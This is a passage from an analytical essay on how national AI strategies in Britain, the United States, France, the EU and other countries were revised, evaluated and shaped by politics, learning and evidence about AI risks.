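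The Labour government published its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) on the same day as the plan and accepted nearly all of it. In the response, Keir Starmer, the prime minister, promised to make Britain "an AI superpower", a phrase the Conservatives had used. Labour also kept the research fellowships and the AI safety institute, which it soon renamed the AI Security Institute. Above all, it kept the Conservatives' approach to regulation, under which existing regulators deal with AI in their own sectors. Clifford called this "pro-innovation" approach a strength that ministers should preserve, although the Conservatives had listed its problems in 2021, including gaps and contradictions between regulators.

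Hesitation over a new law also continued from one government to the next. The Conservatives decided against legislation, but rumours of a law on the most advanced models spread towards the end of their time in office, according to *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Labour promised in its response to consult on such a law, but did not mention the consultation in its progress report a year later.

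The clearest break was over national champions. Clifford argued that the market would not pay for a British challenger to the leading AI companies, and that the government had to act more like Japan's industry ministry, MITI, or Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s. He proposed a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to invest in companies and help them get computing power, data and staff. He doesn't explain why those two bodies succeeded or whether a medium-sized country with little money to spare could do the same, so by Rose's standard he admires their example but has not yet drawn a lesson from it.

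Clifford could have made a stronger case from experience. In 2021 ministers cited four companies as proof of British strength: DeepMind, the chip designer Graphcore, the cybersecurity firm Darktrace and the drug discovery firm BenevolentAI. Google already owned DeepMind. In 2024 Japan's SoftBank bought Graphcore and the American investment firm Thoma Bravo bought Darktrace, so three of the four had foreign owners by the time Clifford's plan came out. A government that had reviewed the old strategy might have started with these sales, but Clifford doesn't mention them and argues instead from where AI might be by 2029.

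### Computing power, shelved and revived

Public computing power is the strongest candidate for a lesson that passed from one party to the other. The Conservatives promised in 2021 to review the country's computing needs, and the review found in March 2023 that Britain had fallen far behind. Rishi Sunak's government then funded two AI supercomputers, in Bristol and Cambridge, which formed a shared AI Research Resource. Labour accepted Clifford's recommendation to expand it.

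A change of government first disrupted the United Kingdom's computing plans. In August 2024 Labour shelved £1.3 billion of its predecessor's projects, comprising £800 million for a large supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource. Ministers said the Conservatives had promised the money without setting it aside, which is an objection to the budgeting rather than to the usefulness of the machines. Five months later the government accepted Clifford's proposal for a twentyfold expansion, and in June 2025 it announced £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh after all.

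The case for expansion is stronger than the case for the twentyfold target. Clifford assumes that computing requirements will keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate they would grow about a thousandfold in five years, so a twentyfold expansion could not keep pace. The target may still be sensible for a country that doesn't want to train the largest models, but Clifford doesn't say how he chose it.

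### A year later

In January 2026 the UK government reported that it had met 38 of the 50 actions in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. By then it had set up five zones for data centres, committed £2 billion to public computing power and given the Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million. The progress report (UK government, 2026) is a better record than anything the Conservatives published on their strategy, and it comes with a public dashboard.

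The score counts commitments, not results. Officials say they still have to bring the data centre zones "from designation to delivery". They measure progress only against the 2025 plan, and they mention earlier governments only as having started pilots that Labour would now expand. Hersey's *In UK's plan for AI-fueled growth, real progress on regulation is hard* (2026) found the least progress on the regulatory aims, the ones where ministers would have to choose between companies and their critics.

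The government had also become less ambitious, although the same party was still in power. Starmer had introduced the plan as one to make the country a superpower. A year later, Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle, wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. On data centres, she said that Britain shouldn't try to "outrun the US or China", according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* She didn't say what had persuaded the government to change its aim.

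### The American research plans

Politics had little visible effect on the United States' AI research plans. The governing party changed before every US revision, so any effect should be clearer there than anywhere else. In October 2016 the Obama administration's National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates research across federal agencies, published a plan with seven aims: long-term research, cooperation between people and AI, ethical and social questions, safety, shared datasets, standards and the research workforce. Trump's first administration updated the plan in June 2019, keeping all seven aims and adding partnerships with companies. Joe Biden's administration updated it again in May 2023, keeping all eight and adding international collaboration.

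It is hard to tell whether anyone learned much from one plan to the next. Officials asked the public for comments before each update, but they did not publish a progress report on the 2016 plan until November 2019, five months after updating it. Congress also required an update at least every three years, in a law that took effect in January 2021, so the 2023 edition would probably have appeared whoever had won the 2020 presidential election.

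### The order of 2023 and its revocation

Biden's most important AI policy was an executive order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. In October 2023 he ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. He also told the federal standards agency, NIST, to write guidance on testing, and other agencies to prevent discrimination caused by AI in areas such as housing and public benefits. The order was not a national AI strategy as defined here, but it shaped American policy more than the research plans did.

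Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this in July 2024, when the order was less than nine months old and agencies were still carrying out its first instructions. Three days after revoking it, Trump ordered officials to review what agencies had done under it, undo whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI, and write an action plan within 180 days. Learning from the order would have required a review before the decision to revoke it, but Trump decided first, before he could have seen many results.

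A government doesn't need results to reject a policy whose aims it dislikes. Republicans objected to the reporting duties as a burden on companies and to the anti-discrimination measures as ideology. Evidence on how well the reporting worked would not have settled the objection to the anti-discrimination measures.

The Trump administration followed with *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It was written by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan sets out more than 90 measures on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The administration had received more than 10,000 public comments beforehand but published no assessment of Biden's programmes.

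Davutoğlu, in *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, calls the plan "classic technonationalism", meaning that it treats AI as a means of economic and geopolitical power. She sees a sharp turn away from Biden's regulatory approach and from cooperation beyond close allies, which is a reasonable reading of the plan's tone. She also claims it was no coincidence that China published its own proposals for governing AI a few days later. This is less convincing, because both dates have ordinary explanations. The American plan came out a day after the 180-day deadline of 22 July, and the Chinese government presented its proposals at an annual conference in Shanghai.

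### What survived each president

Much of the federal machinery outlasted the change of president:

- *Research.* The authors of the Action Plan promised a new edition of the research plan that Obama's officials had started. The same administration asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of this research, by more than half, although it wanted to protect AI. Survival on paper is not the same as money.
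- *Standards.* Congress asked NIST for a voluntary framework on AI risks in the law of January 2021, and the agency published it under Biden in 2023. The authors of the Action Plan kept the framework but wanted NIST to remove its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.
- *Computing power.* The same law set up a task force to plan a national computing resource for researchers, and Biden's officials opened a pilot in 2024. Trump's officials kept it. The AI Now Institute criticises the pilot because it relies partly on donations from AI companies, and nothing in the 2025 plan would reduce that reliance.

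US policy on data centres stayed mostly the same when the administration changed. Six days before leaving office, Biden signed an order offering federal land for them. Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and, in the same document, made his own offer of federal land for data centres. There was good evidence for the policy. In December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had estimated that data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028.

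The parts that lasted mostly had a basis in law or an agency with its own budget, while the parts that were dropped rested on a president's signature. This suggests that continuity came from the difficulty of reversing policies rather than from shared learning. New presidents reverse what they easily can, and going back to Congress is difficult.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. When Trump ordered officials that December to draft a new proposal, he told them to leave state child safety laws alone. The White House's recommendations of March 2026 still asked Congress to override state laws that place heavy burdens on AI developers. The administration had kept its goal of removing state rules but had learned which version lawmakers would not accept. This is a good example of May's political learning, which the test counts as politics.

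### Grading the British and American changes

| Change | Shortcoming named | Evidence from before the decision | Matching remedy | Hall's order | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK 2025: new assessment of AI skills | Yes | Yes, the old data were out of date | Yes | First | Learning |
| UK 2025: twentyfold more public computing power | Yes | Yes, a 2023 review | Yes | First | Learning, after a political detour |
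| UK 2025: national champions | Yes | Little cited | Yes | Second | Politics, with some copying |
| UK 2025–26: law on advanced models promised, then missing | Yes | Cannot tell | No | None | Undecided |
| US 2019 and 2023: new aims in the research plan | Partly | Public comments only | Yes | Second at most | Undecided |
| US 2025: order of 2023 revoked | Yes | No | Cannot tell | Third | Politics |
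| US 2025: NIST framework to be rewritten | Yes | No | Yes | First | Politics |
| US 2025: federal land for data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes | First | Learning |
| US 2026: call to override state laws | Yes | Partly | Yes | Second | Politics |

The revocation is the hardest change to classify. Every president since 2016 has wanted the United States to lead in AI, and the revocation did not alter that goal. But Biden had also set safety and civil rights as goals, and Trump dropped one and demoted the other, so the change counts as third-order even though it took only one signature. Someone who thinks leadership was always the real goal would call it second-order.

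Support for national champions could be interpreted the opposite way. Britain already had public money in AI companies in 2021, when ministers reported more than £372 million of investment through the state-owned British Business Bank. The Sovereign AI Unit is a new way to pursue an existing goal, unless one takes seriously Clifford's hope of British companies at the very front of the field, which would be a new goal.

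Where the table lists "learning", the link between the evidence and the decision is an inference. Clifford doesn't cite the 2023 review of computing power in his footnotes. Trump's officials could have wanted data centres on federal land without reading a laboratory's forecast, since the companies building them were asking for that.

### Continuity, and new governments with old lessons

Political priorities explain when the British and American revisions came and how ministers presented them better than they explain the revisions' content. Labour kept most of what the Conservatives had been doing and chose Clifford, an adviser the Conservatives had trusted. They had appointed him to chair the research agency, and he had represented Sunak in preparing the 2023 summit on AI safety. If party politics had driven the revision, a new governing party after 14 years should have changed more of the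 policy.

This continuity is less of a problem for the argument about AI nationalism. Its supporters expect both parties to court the same companies and fear the same rivals, so they see the unchanged goal of becoming a superpower as confirmation. But the theory can then explain any outcome, since a reversal can be read as a new government serving its own voters and continuity as both governments serving the industry. To make the theory useful, its supporters would have to name a change that rivalry rules out. Kendall's decision not to chase the United States and China on data centres may be one.

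A second reply is that elections are often when governments use lessons they have already learned. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that officials and experts can develop solutions years before a pressing problem and favourable politics allow a government to adopt them. A new administration is one of the most common openings for this. Hall's account of Britain in 1979 is similar. On this view, Clifford's plan is a typical case, because the argument for more computing power had been ready since 2023 and a new minister looking for ideas took it up.

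That reply is persuasive for computing power and skills. It doesn't work for the American revocation, which no earlier report had recommended, and it is unconvincing for national champions. Almost any policy has some supporters in the civil service before it is adopted, so to show that an election let a government act on a lesson officials had already learned, one has to find a document from before the vote in which they recorded it.

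Many governments also changed course without losing power. The ten countries in the table of generations have revised their strategies 18 times, counting Singapore's 2026 update and leaving out the European Union. In only six cases had a different party come to lead the government since the previous document, three of them in the United States and one each in Britain, Australia and Estonia. Excluding China, Egypt and Singapore, whose ruling parties were never likely to lose office, the count is six of 14 revisions.

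In four of the remaining eight cases, three in Japan and one in Canada, the same party was in power but a new prime minister had taken over since the last strategy. Japan's Liberal Democrats changed leaders before every revision, and Mark Carney brought a strong interest in sovereignty to a party that had governed Canada since 2015. Counting only elections would therefore miss some political changes. France is the best counterexample, because Emmanuel Macron was president for all three of its strategies, though a president can change his mind about AI for electoral reasons while in office.

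Davies's history of British policy fits poorly with a simple version of the political view. He divides 2010 to 2023 into four periods, in which ministers concentrated first on digital government and data, then on support for particular industries, then on new AI institutions and finally on safety. Conservative prime ministers led the government throughout, and the turn to safety came within months of ChatGPT's release, without an election. Trump also changed direction in mid-term when he signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments with AI companies, in September 2026, five weeks before the congressional elections.

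## Whether the first strategies were carried out and evaluated before they were replaced

People who explain the revisions by learning, copying or politics usually assume that governments carried out their first strategies. If governments published them mainly to look ambitious, a second strategy is just another announcement and poor evidence that they learned anything. Even a government that carried out its first strategy can learn from the results only if someone evaluates them.

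### Strategies as declarations

Some scholars study AI strategies mainly as attempts to shape what people expect of the technology. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach took this approach to the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany in *Talking AI into Being* (2022). They found that these governments described AI as inevitable and massively disruptive, and appealed to a grand legacy and to international competition, according to *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026). If AI is inevitable, a government can only lead or fall behind, and publishing a strategy is a good way to announce that it intends to lead.

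Bucher and colleagues analysed 22 strategy documents from 21 European countries and observed three committees drafting strategies over six months. They found that the documents tell three kinds of story. Governments attach their society's values to AI, tie the technology to national identity and everyday life, and set fear against hope to make action seem urgent. The drafters did this deliberately, with both the public and other officials in mind.

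This research shows that strategies are written to persuade, but they can also contain a serious programme. A minister who wants a billion euros for research has to win over colleagues and voters, and the fear of falling behind is one of the better arguments available. Bucher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure what readers felt or show that the texts changed what anyone did.

*Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, tries to identify which aims governments meant. It checks whether conditions in each country supported five aims (research, data, ethics, governance and better public services). The evidence supported the aims on research and data, but not the aim of using AI to improve public services, and the researchers suspect that some governments had other motives.

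The evidence doesn't fully support that suspicion. A country with poor digital services has the best reason to promise better ones, yet this method would make its promise look insincere. The researchers also compared the plans with conditions in each country, not with what the governments did next. A better test is to track what governments spend and do after they publish a strategy.

### France: real money for research, little for the rest

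France is the best place to apply that test because its national audit office, the Cour des comptes, has examined the strategy twice. It reported on the research part in April 2023 and on the whole strategy in November 2025, in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). For the second report, the auditors investigated about 20 public bodies, interviewed about 50 people and let the ministries respond before publication.

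President Macron announced the strategy in March 2018. It had four aims: research and higher education, open data, help for the industries AI would affect most, and ethics. The auditors compared what the government planned to spend in 2018–2022 with what it eventually committed, in millions of euros.

| Area | Planned | Committed |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
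| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education, except doctorates | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

France backed its first strategy with nearly €1.3 billion in commitments, and research got about a third more than planned. Four new institutes hold 150 research chairs, and the research body Inria estimates that they funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in four years. The supercomputer Jean Zay opened in 2019, and each time the government expanded it, researchers asked for more computing time than it could provide.

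The sceptics are closer to the truth about the other aims. Help for the economy got less than a third of the planned money, and higher education outside doctorates got none. The government also cancelled a €77 million programme on digital technology in education after more than two years of work, even though the prime minister had announced its launch. According to the Cour des comptes, about a third of the recommendations in the Villani report, the basis for the 2018 strategy, had still largely not been carried out in 2025. This roughly matches what Brookings found in the texts, since the research aims had more support than most of the others.

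### Two new phases without an evaluation

The French government announced the second phase of its strategy in November 2021, before anyone had evaluated the first phase as a whole. The new phase was supposed to turn scientific strength into economic success, and officials later described its guiding aim as spreading AI through the economy. But the government allotted only €10 million, or 1 percent of the phase's final budget, to helping firms adopt AI, compared with 65 percent to research and higher education.

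The government also planned to spend less of its own money than it had promised, €1.06 billion instead of €1.5 billion. By the end of June 2025 it had committed €830 million of this smaller budget and paid out €289 million. The largest programme, a set of university centres called IA Clusters, committed its first money three years after the announcement.

Some of the changes along the way were sensible. In 2021 French officials had not foreseen the rise of generative AI, so they moved money after ChatGPT came out, and the final budget included €136 million for generative AI. They learned in the sense that they changed their minds about what France needed. But like Singapore's government in 2023, they were responding to a new technology, not to evidence of how their own programmes had performed.

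Macron announced the third phase at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, again without a thorough evaluation of the earlier ones. The government had not compared its policies in detail with those of other countries either. The auditors opened their inquiry on 21 February and reported nine months later, too late to influence the launch.

The government describes the three phases much more favorably. The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, in *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), compares them to a rocket launch in which the first phase created good conditions for research, the second made it possible for AI to spread through the economy, and the third will put AI into orbit. The Cour des comptes concluded that the expected spread had not happened and that the civil service was generally behind in its own use of AI.

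The third phase is meant to speed up firms' adoption of AI, which is the right remedy if the auditors are correct. It is unclear whether the phase meets the test for learning. The 2023 audit covered only research, so officials can't have learned from it that adoption was lagging. An expert commission led by Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion had reported in March 2024. It did not claim to have evaluated the strategy, but its report may have given the government the evidence it needed.

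### What the French ministries did with the advice

The 2023 audit's main finding was that putting research first had kept France from falling behind. But it also found that funding periods were too short, the research centres' roles were unclear, and officials had gradually stopped tracking the strategy's indicators. The auditors made seven recommendations and checked in 2025 what had been done about them.

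The ministries had, by their own count, carried out four measures. They agreed on shared indicators, clarified the roles and funding of the research centres, set up a steering committee for research, and added an environmental assessment to each programme. They partly carried out two others, a single budget document for AI policy and a common map of AI courses. They did not forecast how many schoolteachers and university staff with AI training the country would need.

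The score of four out of seven probably overstates the audit's influence. The ministries clarified the centres' roles through the IA Clusters programme, which the government had announced 17 months before the audit was published. The auditors credit the programme with extending funding to five years, but the government had originally planned seven and cut the period to save money. Officials settled on the new indicators in 2024 as part of a wider tidying-up of France 2030, the investment plan that pays for the strategy.

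Of the changes that followed the audit, the steering committee is the one the audit most likely caused. In April 2024, a year after the auditors asked for it, the government wrote the committee into Inria's instructions, and the committee began work that autumn. In Hall's terms, this is at most a second-order change. Similar advice from evaluators had less effect in Canada.

The Cour des comptes made ten new recommendations in 2025. The most important was to replace the national coordinator, who has a deputy and hardly any other staff, with a general secretariat for AI under the prime minister. It also asked for a thorough evaluation of the main programmes since 2018, a step the government had skipped twice.

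### The European Union: counting what governments do

The European Union's plan is harder to evaluate because the European Commission coordinates it while 27 governments carry out much of it. Under the Coordinated Plan of December 2018, every member state was supposed to have a national AI strategy by mid-2019, but they missed that deadline. The Commission and the member states revised the plan in 2021. The revised plan's goal is to raise combined public and private investment in AI to at least €20 billion a year by 2030. Under it, governments should also monitor and evaluate their strategies regularly.

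The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the fullest review of progress. The OECD surveyed all 27 EU governments between July and October 2024, interviewed officials from 23 of them and asked each government to confirm the notes on its country. By December 2024, 24 of the 27 had a national strategy, but only 12 had a dedicated budget for it, and fewer than half had well-defined indicators. More than half said they had evaluated their strategies, but few had published the results, so Britain is not unusual in leaving its evaluation unpublished.

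The OECD team mostly counted activities. Governments reported 91 initiatives for AI in the public sector and 49 in transport, but these totals don't show whether public services or transport improved. Many governments monitor themselves in the same way. Austria's has completed 55 of the 65 measures in its plan, and Malta's tracks 72 action points. Such lists are useful for catching programmes that never started, but much less useful for deciding whether to continue a programme, because a government can complete every measure on its list and still have chosen the wrong ones.

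The survey also relies on governments' own accounts, and France shows why that matters. The OECD report lists France as having regular monitoring, defined indicators and external evaluations. France had all three by 2024, but officials had let the original indicators lapse, and the government had started a new phase without a full evaluation. The OECD also puts France's investment in the first phase at €1.85 billion, about 45 percent more than the Cour des comptes found.

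The European Commission paid for the OECD report, and staff from its AI Office worked closely with the team, which is a reason for caution. The report does, however, criticise fragmented policies and weak cooperation across borders, and it finds that national governments mostly follow their own agendas when they write AI policy.

The report came too late for the next revision. The Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025, two months before the OECD presented the report to officials from member states. Commission staff may have known the main findings by April, since the survey and interviews had ended in December. But the European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*, a summary for the public, uses the findings to support the plan the Commission had already adopted, presenting it as a way to strengthen the cooperation the OECD had examined.

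A report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's own audit body, did come out in time, in 2024. The OECD team cites it in explaining a basic difficulty, which is that AI projects in the EU's research programmes carry no label identifying them as AI. The same is true of the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which has helped to pay for national AI programmes. Anyone drafting the 2025 plan would therefore have struggled to say how much EU money had gone into AI since 2018, let alone what it had achieved. (The EU's later decision to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems changed a law, not the plan.)

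Two member states timed their evaluations better. Three German ministries jointly evaluated their country's strategy in 2023–24 and had the OECD compare Germany's AI sector with those of other countries, so the results will be available for the next revision. Ireland's government assessed progress on its 2021 strategy when it refreshed it in 2024. It then added measures to make small firms more aware of what AI could do for them and to analyse how generative AI would affect particular industries.

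### Hungary: a student does the review

Hungary's government published its AI strategy in 2020, to run until 2030, and was supposed to review it every two years. It had not carried out any of these reviews, according to *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore* (Ferenczy, 2025). Ferenczy, a student at a Budapest college, reviewed 22 of the strategy's 71 goals himself, using official documents, financial records and interviews with senior people in Hungarian AI policy. He looked at what each goal was for, who was responsible, whether it had a deadline and how much public money it had received.

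He estimated that the government had put €4.65 billion into AI, but he could find financial data for only half of the 22 goals he examined. Three projects accounted for 98 percent of the documented money. He also found that reorganising ministries during the strategy had fragmented the work. The full picture is probably worse, because he chose the goals that were most specific and easiest to measure, and the other 49 were presumably vaguer.

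The total needs more caution than the rest of his findings. It is about twice what France's government committed or planned in the first two phases of its strategy combined, and Hungary's economy is far smaller. The OECD found that Hungary had no dedicated AI budget at all. The likeliest explanation is that Ferenczy's estimate includes large projects that are only partly about AI. The strategy's goals include installing smart electricity meters and equipping main roads for self-driving cars, where most of the cost could easily be ordinary hardware. (The study also has at least one slip, because it describes the goal on traffic management in almost the same words as the goal on helping small firms.)

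The goals themselves would have made an official review difficult. Many of the deadlines are for founding a body or writing a document, such as a detailed action plan for AI in healthcare by March 2021. A few goals are more demanding, such as five petaflops of computing power by March 2022, open access to at least 100 public datasets and online AI training for 100,000 people. Even these cover only what the government would provide and don't specify how anyone would benefit.

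Ferenczy wrote his study before the revision, while the government was preparing a new strategy, but ministers have no duty to read or respond to a student's paper.

The table compares the evaluations by when they came, what they measured and what changed afterwards.

| Evaluation | Before the next strategy? | What it measured | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| France 2023, research only | After the second phase began, before the third | Spending, activity and some results | Four of seven recommendations carried out, some already under way |
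| France 2025, whole strategy | No | Spending, activity and some results | Too late to affect the launch of the third phase |
| EU 2025, by the OECD | No, though Commission staff worked on it earlier | Mostly activity | No clear effect on the 2025 plan |
| Hungary 2025, by a student | Yes | Spending and deadlines for 22 goals | Cannot tell |

### Why it is hard to say what a strategy achieved

Even with better timing, it would have been hard to show that a national strategy caused anything. France rose from 13th to fifth place in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025, and the Cour des comptes counts this among early signs of progress. But by June 2025 the government had paid out only 27 percent of the budget for the second phase. The rise may be due more to research spending since 2018, to private companies or to changes in other countries' scores.

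Programmes are often hard to evaluate because they lack a baseline, meaning a measurement from before they began. French officials settled on the indicators for the second phase in 2024, nearly three years after announcing it. The IA Clusters programme is a better model, with a baseline of 39,200 people trained in 2023 and a target of 101,600 a year by 2030. But a count of graduates doesn't show whether they learned anything useful, or how many would have taken an AI course anyway.

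Mixed budgets also make value for money hard to judge. The programmes belonging to France's second-phase strategy cost €1.06 billion. The government had committed €3.4 billion by the end of 2024 to all the AI projects in France 2030. Both figures are correct ways to count the second phase, but they lead to very different conclusions. The ministries found it extremely difficult to reconstruct consistent accounts for the first phase, because the money had come from many existing funds and nobody had kept a full record of which parts were for AI.

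Governments also replace their strategies before the programmes can show results. The French research institutes won their places in 2019, signed their agreements in 2020 and properly started work in 2021, the year the government announced the next phase. A doctorate takes at least three years and building a successful company usually takes longer, so an evaluation in 2021 could have measured little more than how well the launch had gone.

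The hardest part of evaluating a strategy is working out what would have happened without it. Suppose a government gives AI vouchers to small firms in 2022, and the share of them using AI rises from 10 percent to 40 percent by 2025. If the share also rose from 10 to 32 percent among similar firms that applied too late for a voucher, the vouchers account for only about 8 of the 30 points. Most of the firms that started using AI would have done so anyway, because chatbots had become cheap and good. France's government wants 40 percent of firms with more than ten employees to use off-the-shelf AI tools by 2030. If they do, a €10 million programme will probably have caused little of the increase.

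The same problem affects research. Sorbonne University's *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023) cites a rise in AI publications from fewer than 40,000 in 2010 to more than 1.2 million in 2019. With that much growth, almost any country's output would have risen, with or without a strategy. A country's share of the total is a better measure, and Canada's problem became visible through its falling share of elite researchers.

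The OECD's *Review of national policy initiatives in support of digital and AI‑driven innovation* draws lessons from 12 initiatives that seem to work, four of them AI strategies. Most involved universities, companies and government together and mixed public with private money. Those may be good ideas, but to know whether they explain the apparent success, one would also have to look at initiatives that had the same features and failed.

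Comparisons like the voucher one are feasible for single programmes, and they cost little if officials plan them before the money goes out. Juries at France's research agency already assess bids for its programmes, so evaluators could compare the projects that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. A whole strategy has no similar comparison group, because nobody can observe France without its strategy. Comparing countries with and without strategies is of limited help, since the richest countries adopted them first and would probably have been ahead in AI anyway.

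## Whether evidence about AI risks changed the strategies

Evaluators of the early strategies mostly asked what ministries had spent and done. Evidence about AI risks comes from others, such as researchers who test models and accident investigators, and governments had far more of it in 2026 than in 2017. If they learned from it, their newer strategies should name risks more precisely, cite better evidence and respond with public bodies, budgets or rules rather than principles alone.

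### Risk in ten strategies

The table compares the original strategies of five governments with later ones.

| Strategy | Risks named | Evidence cited | Body, budget or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK 2021 | Bias, and in the long term AI that escapes human aims | Concern among researchers | A promised white paper on regulation |
| UK 2025 | The "most significant risks", in general terms | Little | Safety institute kept, more money for regulators |
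| Canada 2017 | Ethical, legal and economic questions, as research topics | None | A small part of CIFAR's programme |
| Canada 2026 | Deepfakes, election disinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy, cyberattacks | Surveys of public trust | C$50 million for the safety institute, certification, planned privacy and online safety laws |
| Singapore 2019 | Misuse of data, loss of trust | General concerns | Voluntary governance framework |
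| Singapore 2023 | Attacks on AI models, systems nobody can explain | Worldwide concern about generative AI | Voluntary testing tools and guidelines |
| Australia 2021 | Bias, loss of trust | Little | Eight voluntary ethics principles |
| Australia 2025 | Crime, abuse of women and girls, harm to First Nations people, bias, disinformation, cyber threats | Reviews of existing laws | New safety institute, existing laws |
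| US 2016 | Unsafe systems, bias, and in the long term AI that improves itself | Academic research | Research priorities for federal agencies |
| US 2025 | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, foreign models, deepfakes in court | Little | Federal testing of models, a screening rule for DNA orders |

Canada, Singapore and Australia became more specific about AI risks. In 2017 Canada's government treated AI ethics as a subject for CIFAR's researchers. In 2026 it described deepfakes as a form of sexual violence and worried about automated decisions in hiring, lending and healthcare. Singapore's government says in its OECD database entry that the "inscrutability" of large language models makes it hard to judge whether their output is valid or even legal.

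Britain and the United States became less specific about the largest risks. In 2016 Obama's officials wrote about how to keep AI safe if it learned to rewrite its own software. In 2021 the British government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) whose aims differ from ours. Neither government had much evidence at the time. Clifford had more when he wrote his 2025 plan, but he mentions the most serious risks only in general terms. British ministers had by then set up one of the largest government teams in the world for testing AI models, although the two British strategies alone would suggest that they had lost interest in the subject.

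Canada's government reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and that 36 percent think it harms society while 34 percent think it benefits society. The government treats these opinions mainly as an obstacle to adoption. They are not evidence of whether the fears are justified. The government also writes that there is "considerable evidence" that AI harms fall hardest on Indigenous people and other disadvantaged groups, but it cites none.

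Australia's is the best documented of the five later strategies. *Keep Australians safe*, the risk section of the 2025 plan, cites a Treasury review that found consumer law already protects people who buy AI products, as well as reviews of the rules for healthcare and medical software. These reviews examined the law rather than what AI systems can do.

### Summits, institutes and an international report

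Most of what governments did about the risks of advanced AI between 2023 and 2025 began outside their strategies. In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, on purpose or by accident. The signatories were most worried about cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation. No such catastrophe had happened, so governments were acting on what researchers expected of future models. ChatGPT, released a year earlier, had made those expectations easier to believe.

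Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the summit. The British one grew out of a taskforce the government funded with £100 million that spring. Japan launched its institute in February 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul that May, ten governments and the European Union agreed to link such bodies in a network. Singapore named a research centre as its institute the same month, and Canada and South Korea launched theirs in November. The institutes test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and study ways to make models safer. They mostly rely on companies for access and can't order them to change a model.

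The spread of these institutes looks partly like copying. Several governments took the name and many of the duties from Britain's institute within about a year, and the network gave them a reason to have an institute whether or not they could staff one. But the arrival of the same powerful models in every country at once also explains much of the spread, since few governments had anyone who could test them. We can't tell how much each cause contributed without knowing what each government considered before it decided.

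The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, the clearest example in AI policy of epistemic learning, or learning from recognised experts. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts, some chosen by about 30 governments, wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025. The report summarises what scientists know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and, by design, recommends no policies. This makes it easier for governments with different politics to accept, but also easy for them to praise without acting on it.

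The strategies suggest that the International AI Safety Report had little direct influence. Australia's officials mention it as a project their country contributes to but use none of its findings. Canada's government doesn't mention it in the chapter on safety, although it boasts elsewhere about the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio. Clifford's plan appeared 16 days before the first full edition, so he could have used only the interim version of May 2024.

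### Paris and the change of name

The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, focused less on safety. It drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with about 100 from 30 countries at Bletchley (GIGA 2025). Sixty-two countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, interprets the refusals as a sign that both had moved from leading the international discussion of safety to putting their own security first.

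That is a fair description of the American position. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The description fits Britain less well, because the British government complained that the statement had too little on global governance and the harder questions of national security. That is at least partly an objection that the statement was too weak.

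Three days after the summit ended, Peter Kyle renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute had already been testing models for weapons and cyber risks, so much of its work stayed the same. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it also continued testing models.

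Kyle published no assessment showing that the institute's work on bias had been wasted, so the change doesn't pass the test for learning. Politics is a more likely explanation, since the new American administration disliked the word "safety" and Britain wanted good relations with it. By mid-2025, national security was the main official reason for testing models in both countries, although few national strategies list it as a goal.

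### Australia before the breach

Australia is a good case for studying how evidence about risk affects policy, because its government considered strict rules, dropped them and then promised new ones within about two years.

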